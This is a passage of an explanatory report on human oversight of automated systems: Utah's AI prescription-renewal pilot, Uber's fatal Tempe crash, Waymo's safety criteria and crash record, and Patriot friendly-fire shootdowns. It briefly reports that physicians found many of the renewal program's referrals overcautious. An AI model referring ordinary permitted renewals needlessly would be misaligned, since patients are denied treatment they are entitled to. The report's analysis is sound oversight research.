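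Doctronic's own physicians supplied these judgments, and the office has begun an independent review. A greater weakness is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the program had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the program failed to ask, the physician might approve the renewal as well. The reference readers in the eye trial had better evidence than the program, but these physicians mostly had the same evidence, so their agreement with the program is a poor test for errors caused by missing information.

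About three months into the pilot, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It described the disagreements between physicians and the program as posing at most minor-to-moderate risk. An outside security test found weaknesses that a user might deliberately exploit, though the office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

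Fierce Healthcare reports that the pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months, so a physician had approved every renewal. The program had therefore been tested only as an assistant, not yet as an autonomous system. The agreement's first term ended in October, and continuing it required a new decision by the office.

### What 250 renewals without a serious error would show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one group of medicines and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, and errors occur independently, the probability of such a clean run is

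(1 − p)²⁵⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so the true rate is probably below 1 in 84 but could be nearly that high. In 10,000 further renewals, up to about 120 could be seriously mistaken. Ten error-free renewals of a blood thinner, as in the example of the old rule, would be consistent with an error rate as high as 26%.

The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every serious error, which is generous because they cannot notice a problem that nobody has recorded. If they notice only half of these errors, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of 2.4%.

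If another 1,000 renewals in phase 2 also showed no serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate for all 1,250 would fall to about 0.24%, or 1 in 417. The same calculation applies to driverless cars, where the events are much rarer. In phase 2, however, the physician sees a mistake only after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, so the review protects the patient only if someone can reach them before the drug does harm. Fierce Healthcare describes phase 2 as a check of only 10% of cases, which would be weaker than the agreement requires.

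If 120 of 10,000 renewals in phase 3 were seriously wrong, a 10% sample would contain about 12 of them. The other roughly 108 patients would depend on the pharmacist or their own doctor to catch the error. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous.

The acceptable error rate depends on the drug. A needless month of allergy tablets does little harm, while a blood thinner can be dangerous for someone who has developed a stomach ulcer. A single requirement of 250 renewals applies the same standard to both. It would be better to set a maximum error rate for each drug group first and calculate the number of reviews from it.

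### Objections from doctors and the state's reply

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

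The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop phase 1, but it does not answer the board's concern about the later phases. The American College of Physicians addressed those phases, writing that agreement between the program and reviewing physicians does not by itself show that independent use is safe.

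The state's better argument is that it would be unfair to compare the program with an ideal consultation rather than with ordinary practice. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records without asking the prescriber. Patients also come to harm when they cannot get their medicine, and 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary-care provider.

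But the memorandum acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete. The database shows which drugs a patient has collected but not their blood tests or new diagnoses, which matter most in long-term treatment. The office recommended that Doctronic invite patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment, though patients could decline both.

The office considered this enough because the list of about 190 drugs leaves out controlled substances, injections and medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is incomplete, since the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, for which the memorandum says kidney tests are relevant. The memorandum also proposes a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone, and screening questions and regular physician visits for those on blood thinners. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for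 irregular heartbeats, and the headache drug butalbital from the list.

Alan Smith, the board's chair, says many patients' circumstances have changed when he sees them after six months (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch. A supporter of such programs at the Cicero Institute, a think tank, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors and Doctronic both have an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't show whether the program asks the right questions.

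### Who answers for a harmful renewal

Doctronic at first took almost the opposite position on liability from IDx. In its terms of service, the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The office now states in its published answers that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must carry insurance for AI-related risks or insure themselves.

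A physician's name appears on every prescription, including those the program would issue alone. The office says the licensing standards for these physicians have not changed. But in the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to act against a physician merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the program, though patients can still sue. This promise is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it makes the name on the prescription a weak safeguard.

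### When the software changes

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it, called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, how each one will be tested and the results it must achieve, and the effect on benefits and risks. The maker can then release changes that follow the plan without a new application. Other changes need a new application if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

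For example, a maker might plan to retrain the part of an eye program that detects bleeding. The plan could require the new version to detect at least 170 of 200 cases in stored photographs and to miss no sight-threatening case that the old version found. The maker should add fresh cases over time and limit the number of attempts, because repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If such a version has a 2.5% chance of passing, ten independent attempts give a 22% chance that at least one will pass.

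Stored photographs also cannot show how clinic staff will manage with new equipment. When the maker of IDx-DR moved to a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye and covers less of the retina, the change was large enough to justify a new trial, which the company ran at eight primary-care sites in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the company designed the study with FDA input and registered its goals in advance.

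Utah's agreement has no equivalent. Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates and training the program on clinical outcomes, but has no provision for restarting the count of reviewed renewals after an update. The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

The gap matters because Doctronic is already considering a change. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found many referrals overcautious. This might spare patients needless delays, but the program could also approve requests that the old version would have referred to a physician. If Doctronic tuned the program after 250 clean renewals, those renewals would not establish the new version's error rate. The state should require a new supervised period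 for any change to the approval or referral rules, and it should set the number of reviews before the change.

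## Driverless cars: from the safety driver to release criteria

Developers of driverless cars withdraw the safety driver in stages, much as Utah plans to withdraw the physician from Doctronic's renewals. The safety driver is an employee who sits at the wheel during testing and is supposed to take over when the software fails. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver was on board. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. It relies on tests before each software release, monitoring afterwards, and remote staff who help when a car cannot handle a situation by itself.

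### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. A Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's driving system was approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

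| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has detected nothing yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
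| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

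The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but took 4.4 seconds to recognise an emergency. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her steadily crossing the road. It then predicted that she would stay where she was if it had classified her as an unknown object, or travel along her lane if it had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to expect them.

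Uber suppressed braking because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard, unless the safety driver took over first. It gave no alert when that second began. Afterwards it braked firmly only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though firm braking would have made the impact less severe.

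The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from the point of collision, which was too late to help. The safety driver looked up about a second before impact and took nearly all of that time to start turning the wheel. Someone who reacted to the alert as quickly would have acted well after the collision. Even an alert at the start of the suppressed second would have left that person only about 0.2 seconds to brake, enough to slow the car by roughly 4 mph.

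The safety driver was supposed to watch the road without waiting for alerts. The NTSB found that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Oversight was therefore possible on that road, but it required constant attention to a task that almost never called for action. The safety driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. She was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

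That is worse than the wandering attention that vigilance researchers measure. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised the company for doing too little about it. Uber had a camera pointed at its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, who had to watch the road and also record events on a tablet.

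Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own braking active. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which makes the results optimistic, but in a British laboratory's closed-course tests, the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

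When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that raised an alarm if the driver looked away for several seconds. It left Volvo's braking system switched on and changed its own system to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. The braking changes would probably have protected Herzberg better than a more conscientious safety driver, because they don't depend on anyone's attention.

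### Waymo's criteria for releasing software

Without a safety driver, the company has to find dangerous faults before passengers get in. Developers usually present their evidence in a safety case. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes this as a formal explanation of how a company determines that its system is safe enough for public roads, supported by evidence. The standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk", since no car can be free of risk.

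Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, all of them Waymo employees, list twelve criteria that the company applies to each new combination of hardware and software:

| Criterion | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| System safety | Analysis of hazards from malfunctions, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Ratings of how easily an attack could succeed and what harm it could do |
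| Verification and validation | A passed test for each requirement, and a risk assessment for each one not passed |
| Collision avoidance | Results in conflicts started by other road users, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and strandings |
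| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of compliance in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Review of events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity risk | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Investigation of each reported bug according to its worst plausible result |
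| Risk management | Tracking of remaining risks above "very low" until someone resolves them |
| Field safety | Continuous monitoring in service, with the option of suspending it |

Waymo tests collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. This is a demanding comparison, because many human drivers who crash are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. The test does not show how often such conflicts occur, so the company also needs the predicted crash rate.

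Three groups at Waymo take part in the decision. An expert responsible for each method reports the results and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior managers weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and approves the release afterwards. A separate team writes the safety case and challenges the reasoning behind it, but everyone involved works for the company.

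The Safety Board also decides where and how widely to use the software. It can exclude dense fog, introduce a release gradually or limit the miles driven in a city. A limit on miles reduces the harm that an undiscovered fault can do, because

expected serious crashes = crashes per mile × miles driven

If a new release caused one serious crash per 10 million miles, for example, and the company limited it to 1 million miles before reviewing the results, the chance of such a crash before the review would be about 10%. The limit reduces this risk even if nobody knows what the fault is.

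Favarò and colleagues publish no target figures. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to establish readiness. Waymo sets targets in advance but uses judgment to weigh the results on its twelve criteria together. A single poor indicator seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, although single events have blocked releases before. This flexibility is reasonable because no formula can add the risk of hacking to the risk of hitting a cyclist. But it means outsiders cannot tell whether a release met its targets or the Safety Board approved it despite a shortfall, whereas anyone can check the eye-screening program's results against its published thresholds.

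### What remote staff can and cannot do

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe Waymo's service as having no human driver, in the vehicle or remotely. Its remote staff, called fleet response agents, answer questions that the software sends in particular situations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An agent might confirm that a lane is closed, but cannot react in time when a child runs into the road. At 25 mph a car travels 22 metres in two seconds, and the agent would need longer than that to open the request and understand the scene.

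Remote help therefore works only if the car can wait for it. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that these vehicles are generally programmed to stop and request help when they are unsure. Stopping can give a remote agent minutes to solve what would otherwise be an emergency, provided the stopped car is not a danger and not too many cars request help at once.

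Neither condition held in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic signals across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally to request confirmation from a remote agent. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, which remote help depends on.

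A calculation with invented figures shows why a remote team that is ample on ordinary days can fail badly in a power cut. Suppose 1,000 cars each need a one-minute answer every four hours. They send about four requests a minute, and ten agents can answer ten requests a minute. During a power cut, each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. The agents can still answer only ten requests a minute, which keeps 100 cars moving. The other 900 stand in the road, each for about an hour and a half. Doubling the number of agents would keep only 200 cars moving, so removing most of the requests helps more.

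The stopped cars harmed people outside them. At a city hearing summarised by SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, officials said at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires. The surge in requests had also slowed answers on Waymo's phone line for emergency crews. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if agents handle each car separately.

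Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. That seems right, although software and staffing are hard to separate here because the software determined how often the cars requested help from staff. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo promised to improve how its software handles power cuts. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the episode showed a need to regulate remote operation.

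Waymo's published criteria include rates of strandings and of delays to other vehicles. These averages can miss the danger of many cars being stranded at once, because 500 strandings that would be a nuisance over a year can close a city's streets if they happen on one evening. A better test would simulate the loss of signals and mobile networks across a whole city and measure how many cars are still moving after an hour.

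### Why miles without a death prove little at first

Companies often cite the distance their cars have driven. Proving anything about deaths takes a very large distance because human drivers cause few deaths per mile.

Suppose a car's true rate is *r* deaths per mile and deaths occur independently. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is

e^(−rn)

As with the 250 prescription renewals, setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

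e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

After *n* miles without a death, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the figure used in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of research from the RAND Corporation. To bring the upper limit down to that rate, a fleet must drive

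3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, the RAND report of 2016, concluded that test-driving alone could not provide this evidence before release. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

Uber's experience shows how little a smaller number of miles can establish about safety. Before the crash, its cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Even with no deaths, that distance supports only an upper limit of one death per 187,000 miles, nearly 500 times the human rate.

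If a single death occurs, the upper limit becomes about 4.74/n, and the fleet needs 435 million miles to reach the same standard. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far more miles. A car that really caused 20% fewer deaths would need roughly 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating this with 95% confidence.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2025) complains that Kalra and Paddock cite neither of two aerospace papers that made related calculations almost a quarter of a century earlier. In the same exchange, Koopman calls the work dated and says that researchers have since explored many limits to such calculations. One limit is that the formula assumes a constant rate, which a software update can change, as it could for Doctronic's renewals. Another is that miles driven on quiet roads are weak evidence of safety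 on difficult ones.

Developers therefore need evidence from less serious events, which accumulate much faster, and from simulations and closed courses. But a system that is very good at avoiding minor collisions might not be equally good at avoiding fatal ones.

### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel. It compares Waymo's crashes with a human benchmark built from police reports and estimates of the distance driven. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the main results were 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians.

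The company has since extended the comparison on its website. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

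The first row represents about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Chance can hardly explain such a gap, and the true reduction is probably at least 85%. But with so few crashes, any missing case matters. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Two more cases would still leave a reduction of 91%.

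The record is much less informative about deaths alone. The national rate would produce about three deaths over this distance, so even with no deaths, the distance would fall slightly short of the 275 million miles. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's benchmark covers surface streets in the cities it serves.

Such comparisons depend heavily on the benchmark, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out. Waymo limits its benchmark to passenger vehicles on the kinds of street it uses, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where it drives most. It also assumes that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark for any injury would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%, so Waymo would still have an advantage even if the assumption were badly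 wrong.

A more serious criticism is that a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody aboard to be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all driverless operators, most of them from Waymo. Above a certain severity, 28% of crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap. Whether a car is empty does not affect how often it crashes, however. Waymo's figures also show the same 82% reduction for airbag deployments as for injuries, and airbag deployments depend much less on whether anyone is aboard.

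Rear-end crashes are the weakest part of Waymo's record. They make up almost half of its injury crashes, and its cars had only 48% fewer of them than the benchmark. Usually the other driver ran into the driverless car. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. Abrupt braking by the driverless car could cause some of these collisions, even when the driver behind is legally at fault. Jang tested for this indirectly, by checking how often the cars were stationary when hit, and found no sign of it.

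Waymo's employees wrote many of these studies, but other evidence supports their findings. Jang cites a 2026 analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for the general driving population and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety technology, so newer cars alone do not explain Waymo's advantage.

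None of this applies automatically to other places or companies. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. A good record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how well the cars would drive in snow, and it provides no evidence about a competitor's software.

### Faults that appear after release

A fleet with a good crash record can still have a dangerous fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because their software could let them pass stopped school buses with their lights flashing and stop arms extended. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 such incidents since the start of the school year, some after Waymo had changed the software. Waymo carried out the recall through another software update and kept the cars on the road.

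None of the reported passes of school buses had injured a child, so they did not appear in the crash statistics. But drivers must stop for a school bus because a child may step out from behind it, and a car that fails to stop may pass many buses before it hits a child. Waymo's criteria cover compliance with road rules, but the fault still reached the public. The first repair did not remove it, which suggests that the tests did not reproduce the situations the buses encountered.

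The buses had cameras that recorded passing vehicles, and the school district counted the violations. This was effective system-level oversight by people who could not stop any of the cars. It worked because the fault was visible from outside and recurred in one city. A fault that appears once in each of 20 cities would be much harder for local officials to recognise, so a national body needs to collect their reports.

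### What the law requires

In 2018 Uber did not need approval from Arizona or the federal government before running its tests. The NTSB criticised Arizona for having no application process that examined safety. It also recommended that the federal road safety agency require companies to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and that the agency evaluate them. Newer rules elsewhere go further by making a safety case a condition of approval.

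The United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations for much of the world has drafted a regulation on automated driving. A manufacturer would have to present a safety case and show that it manages safety competently throughout the vehicle's life. Authorities would audit this evidence and check it with tests on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer would also have to monitor its vehicles in use and report safety problems. The working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. Even if adopted then, the regulation could not take effect before early 2027.

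Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of it is not yet in operation. The government plans to start the full approval scheme in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then. Under the Act, ministers must write safety principles designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives itself.

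Some authorised cars will still have a person in the driving seat who must take over on request. The Act protects that person from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A request must give them enough time to take over, and the car must be able to handle the situation safely if they do not respond. Uber's alert in Tempe would have failed both requirements.

The British standard is also stricter than the benchmark in most crash statistics, which compare driverless cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. If, for example, careful and competent drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's advantage for any reported injury would shrink from 82% to 64%, and a car only 30% better than average would fail the standard. Waymo's comparison with a model of an attentive driver is closer to what the Act requires, but the company has not published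 the scores its software must reach, and British officials would need to see them before relying on that test.

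## Patriot missiles and the military's operational tests

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. As in the Tempe crash, people had to step in late, after the automated system had misidentified the object it detected.

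In 2003, the Patriot's computer distinguished missiles from aircraft using criteria that engineers had written, rather than machine learning. The incidents are still relevant to AI because the difficulties came largely from the limits on what the crews could know and do within a minute.

### Two modes of firing

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot missile system as a US Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

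The Army took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and the Army was prepared to accept mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly jets and drones, where classification errors are much more likely. Early studies found that its rules were too "brittle" for ordinary air threats because they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

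That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley recalls reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army came to trust the mode. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the likely consequences, and an officer who investigated the 2003 incidents later remarked that Hawley had predicted all of them.

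### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared showing an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

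The battery sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. Its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so its crew did not know they were unidentified. The Patriot crew launched in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. It describes them as newly trained, while the inquiry describes them as fully trained, and both may be true. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on the weapons Iraq had or on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer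 would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile.

The crew had almost no independent evidence. The absence of an IFF reply was already one of the computer's criteria, so confirming it gave them no new information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

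The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled all of the Tornado's IFF equipment. The planners who set the aircraft's route home had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but the British inquiry describes a crew deciding to launch. On either account, the crew could have prevented the shot but did not know enough to see that they should. US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

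### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. Hawley says there was no missile and that radar interference had produced a false track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired at once. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

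The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on Central Command's summary. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified headquarters, which made the same mistake. A second battery, closer to the front, then reported a missile heading toward it. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and headquarters ordered two missiles to be launched.

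The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. In Hawley's account, nobody approved the shot, and a step that commanders had added for safety caused the launch. In Central Command's, several people approved it, but their agreement was little protection if the same interference had misled them all. Having two people review a face match is likewise little protection when a strong resemblance deceives both.

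The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unjustified, for the officer who gave the order. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts may be accurate, since superiors can reject a board's recommendation.

### Two mistakes among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

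But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or about one per 20,500 sorties. Those two errors made up 18% of the 11 occasions on which it fired at something it had classified as a missile. If Iraq had launched 500 missiles, the same two errors would have made up 0.4% of engagements. The same arithmetic explains why most patients flagged by a heart test in a general clinic can be healthy. The Army had trained its crews for heavy missile attacks, in which trusting the computer makes sense, and then sent them to a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

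According to *patriot plane postmortem* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing director, said at the time that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. This is a fair criticism of the campaign's planning, but a rule against firing at aircraft would not have saved either jet, because the computer had classified both as missiles. Narrower criteria based on the missiles Iraq had would have been more useful in the Tornado's case.

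The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. The main identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units shared too little information. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the panel wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

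The Army added further checks on the decision to fire and taught trainees to question the computer's classification. According to Hawley, however, it did not substantially lengthen training, and under its personnel rules it still reassigned operators before they became proficient.

Misidentification remains a danger in crowded airspace. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that an American aircraft shot down an F-16 in December. People make such mistakes without automation too, so we cannot tell from these cases alone whether automatic firing makes them more common.

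A neural network might separate Tornados from missiles better than the rules of 2003 did, but it would make an investigation harder. The British inquiry could read the criteria and see that they were too broad, and nobody can read a neural network's criteria in that way. The crew would still have only a minute to decide, based on a symbol from a system that had usually been right before.

### Why missile defence leaves people with a veto

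In a hypothetical attack, ten missiles arrive together and a battery must fire at each within 60 seconds. The crew needs 15 seconds to check and approve one shot. If they must approve every shot, they can approve only four, and six missiles get through. In automatic mode the battery can fire at all ten, but the crew can still check only four. If one of the ten tracks is a friendly aircraft, they have a 40% chance of examining it in time.

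The mode therefore determines what happens when nobody intervenes. If a crew is overloaded or inattentive in semi-automatic mode, incoming missiles hit the people it is defending, whereas in automatic mode the system can kill a friendly pilot. The choice between these errors depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft commanders expect.

Most human control then has to come beforehand. Commanders can take days to consider operating conditions such as when to switch to automatic mode, which criteria to load, and which corridors returning aircraft should use. The Defense Science Board recommended such corridors. In 2003, however, the Army left crews with criteria written for the whole world and an all-or-nothing automatic mode whose decisions they had few chances to influence.

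Hawley does not oppose automatic firing, because crews could not cope with a large missile attack if they had to approve each shot. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, though nobody was harmed as a result because no more missiles came.

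Hawley is more pessimistic about the veto. The law on air and missile defence has long required "positive human control", but nobody has clearly defined the term, and in his experience developers consider the requirement met if someone is sitting at the controls. He thinks a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Even with good training, people who must stay alert through uneventful hours and then understand a situation within a minute will often fail.

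### Developmental and operational tests

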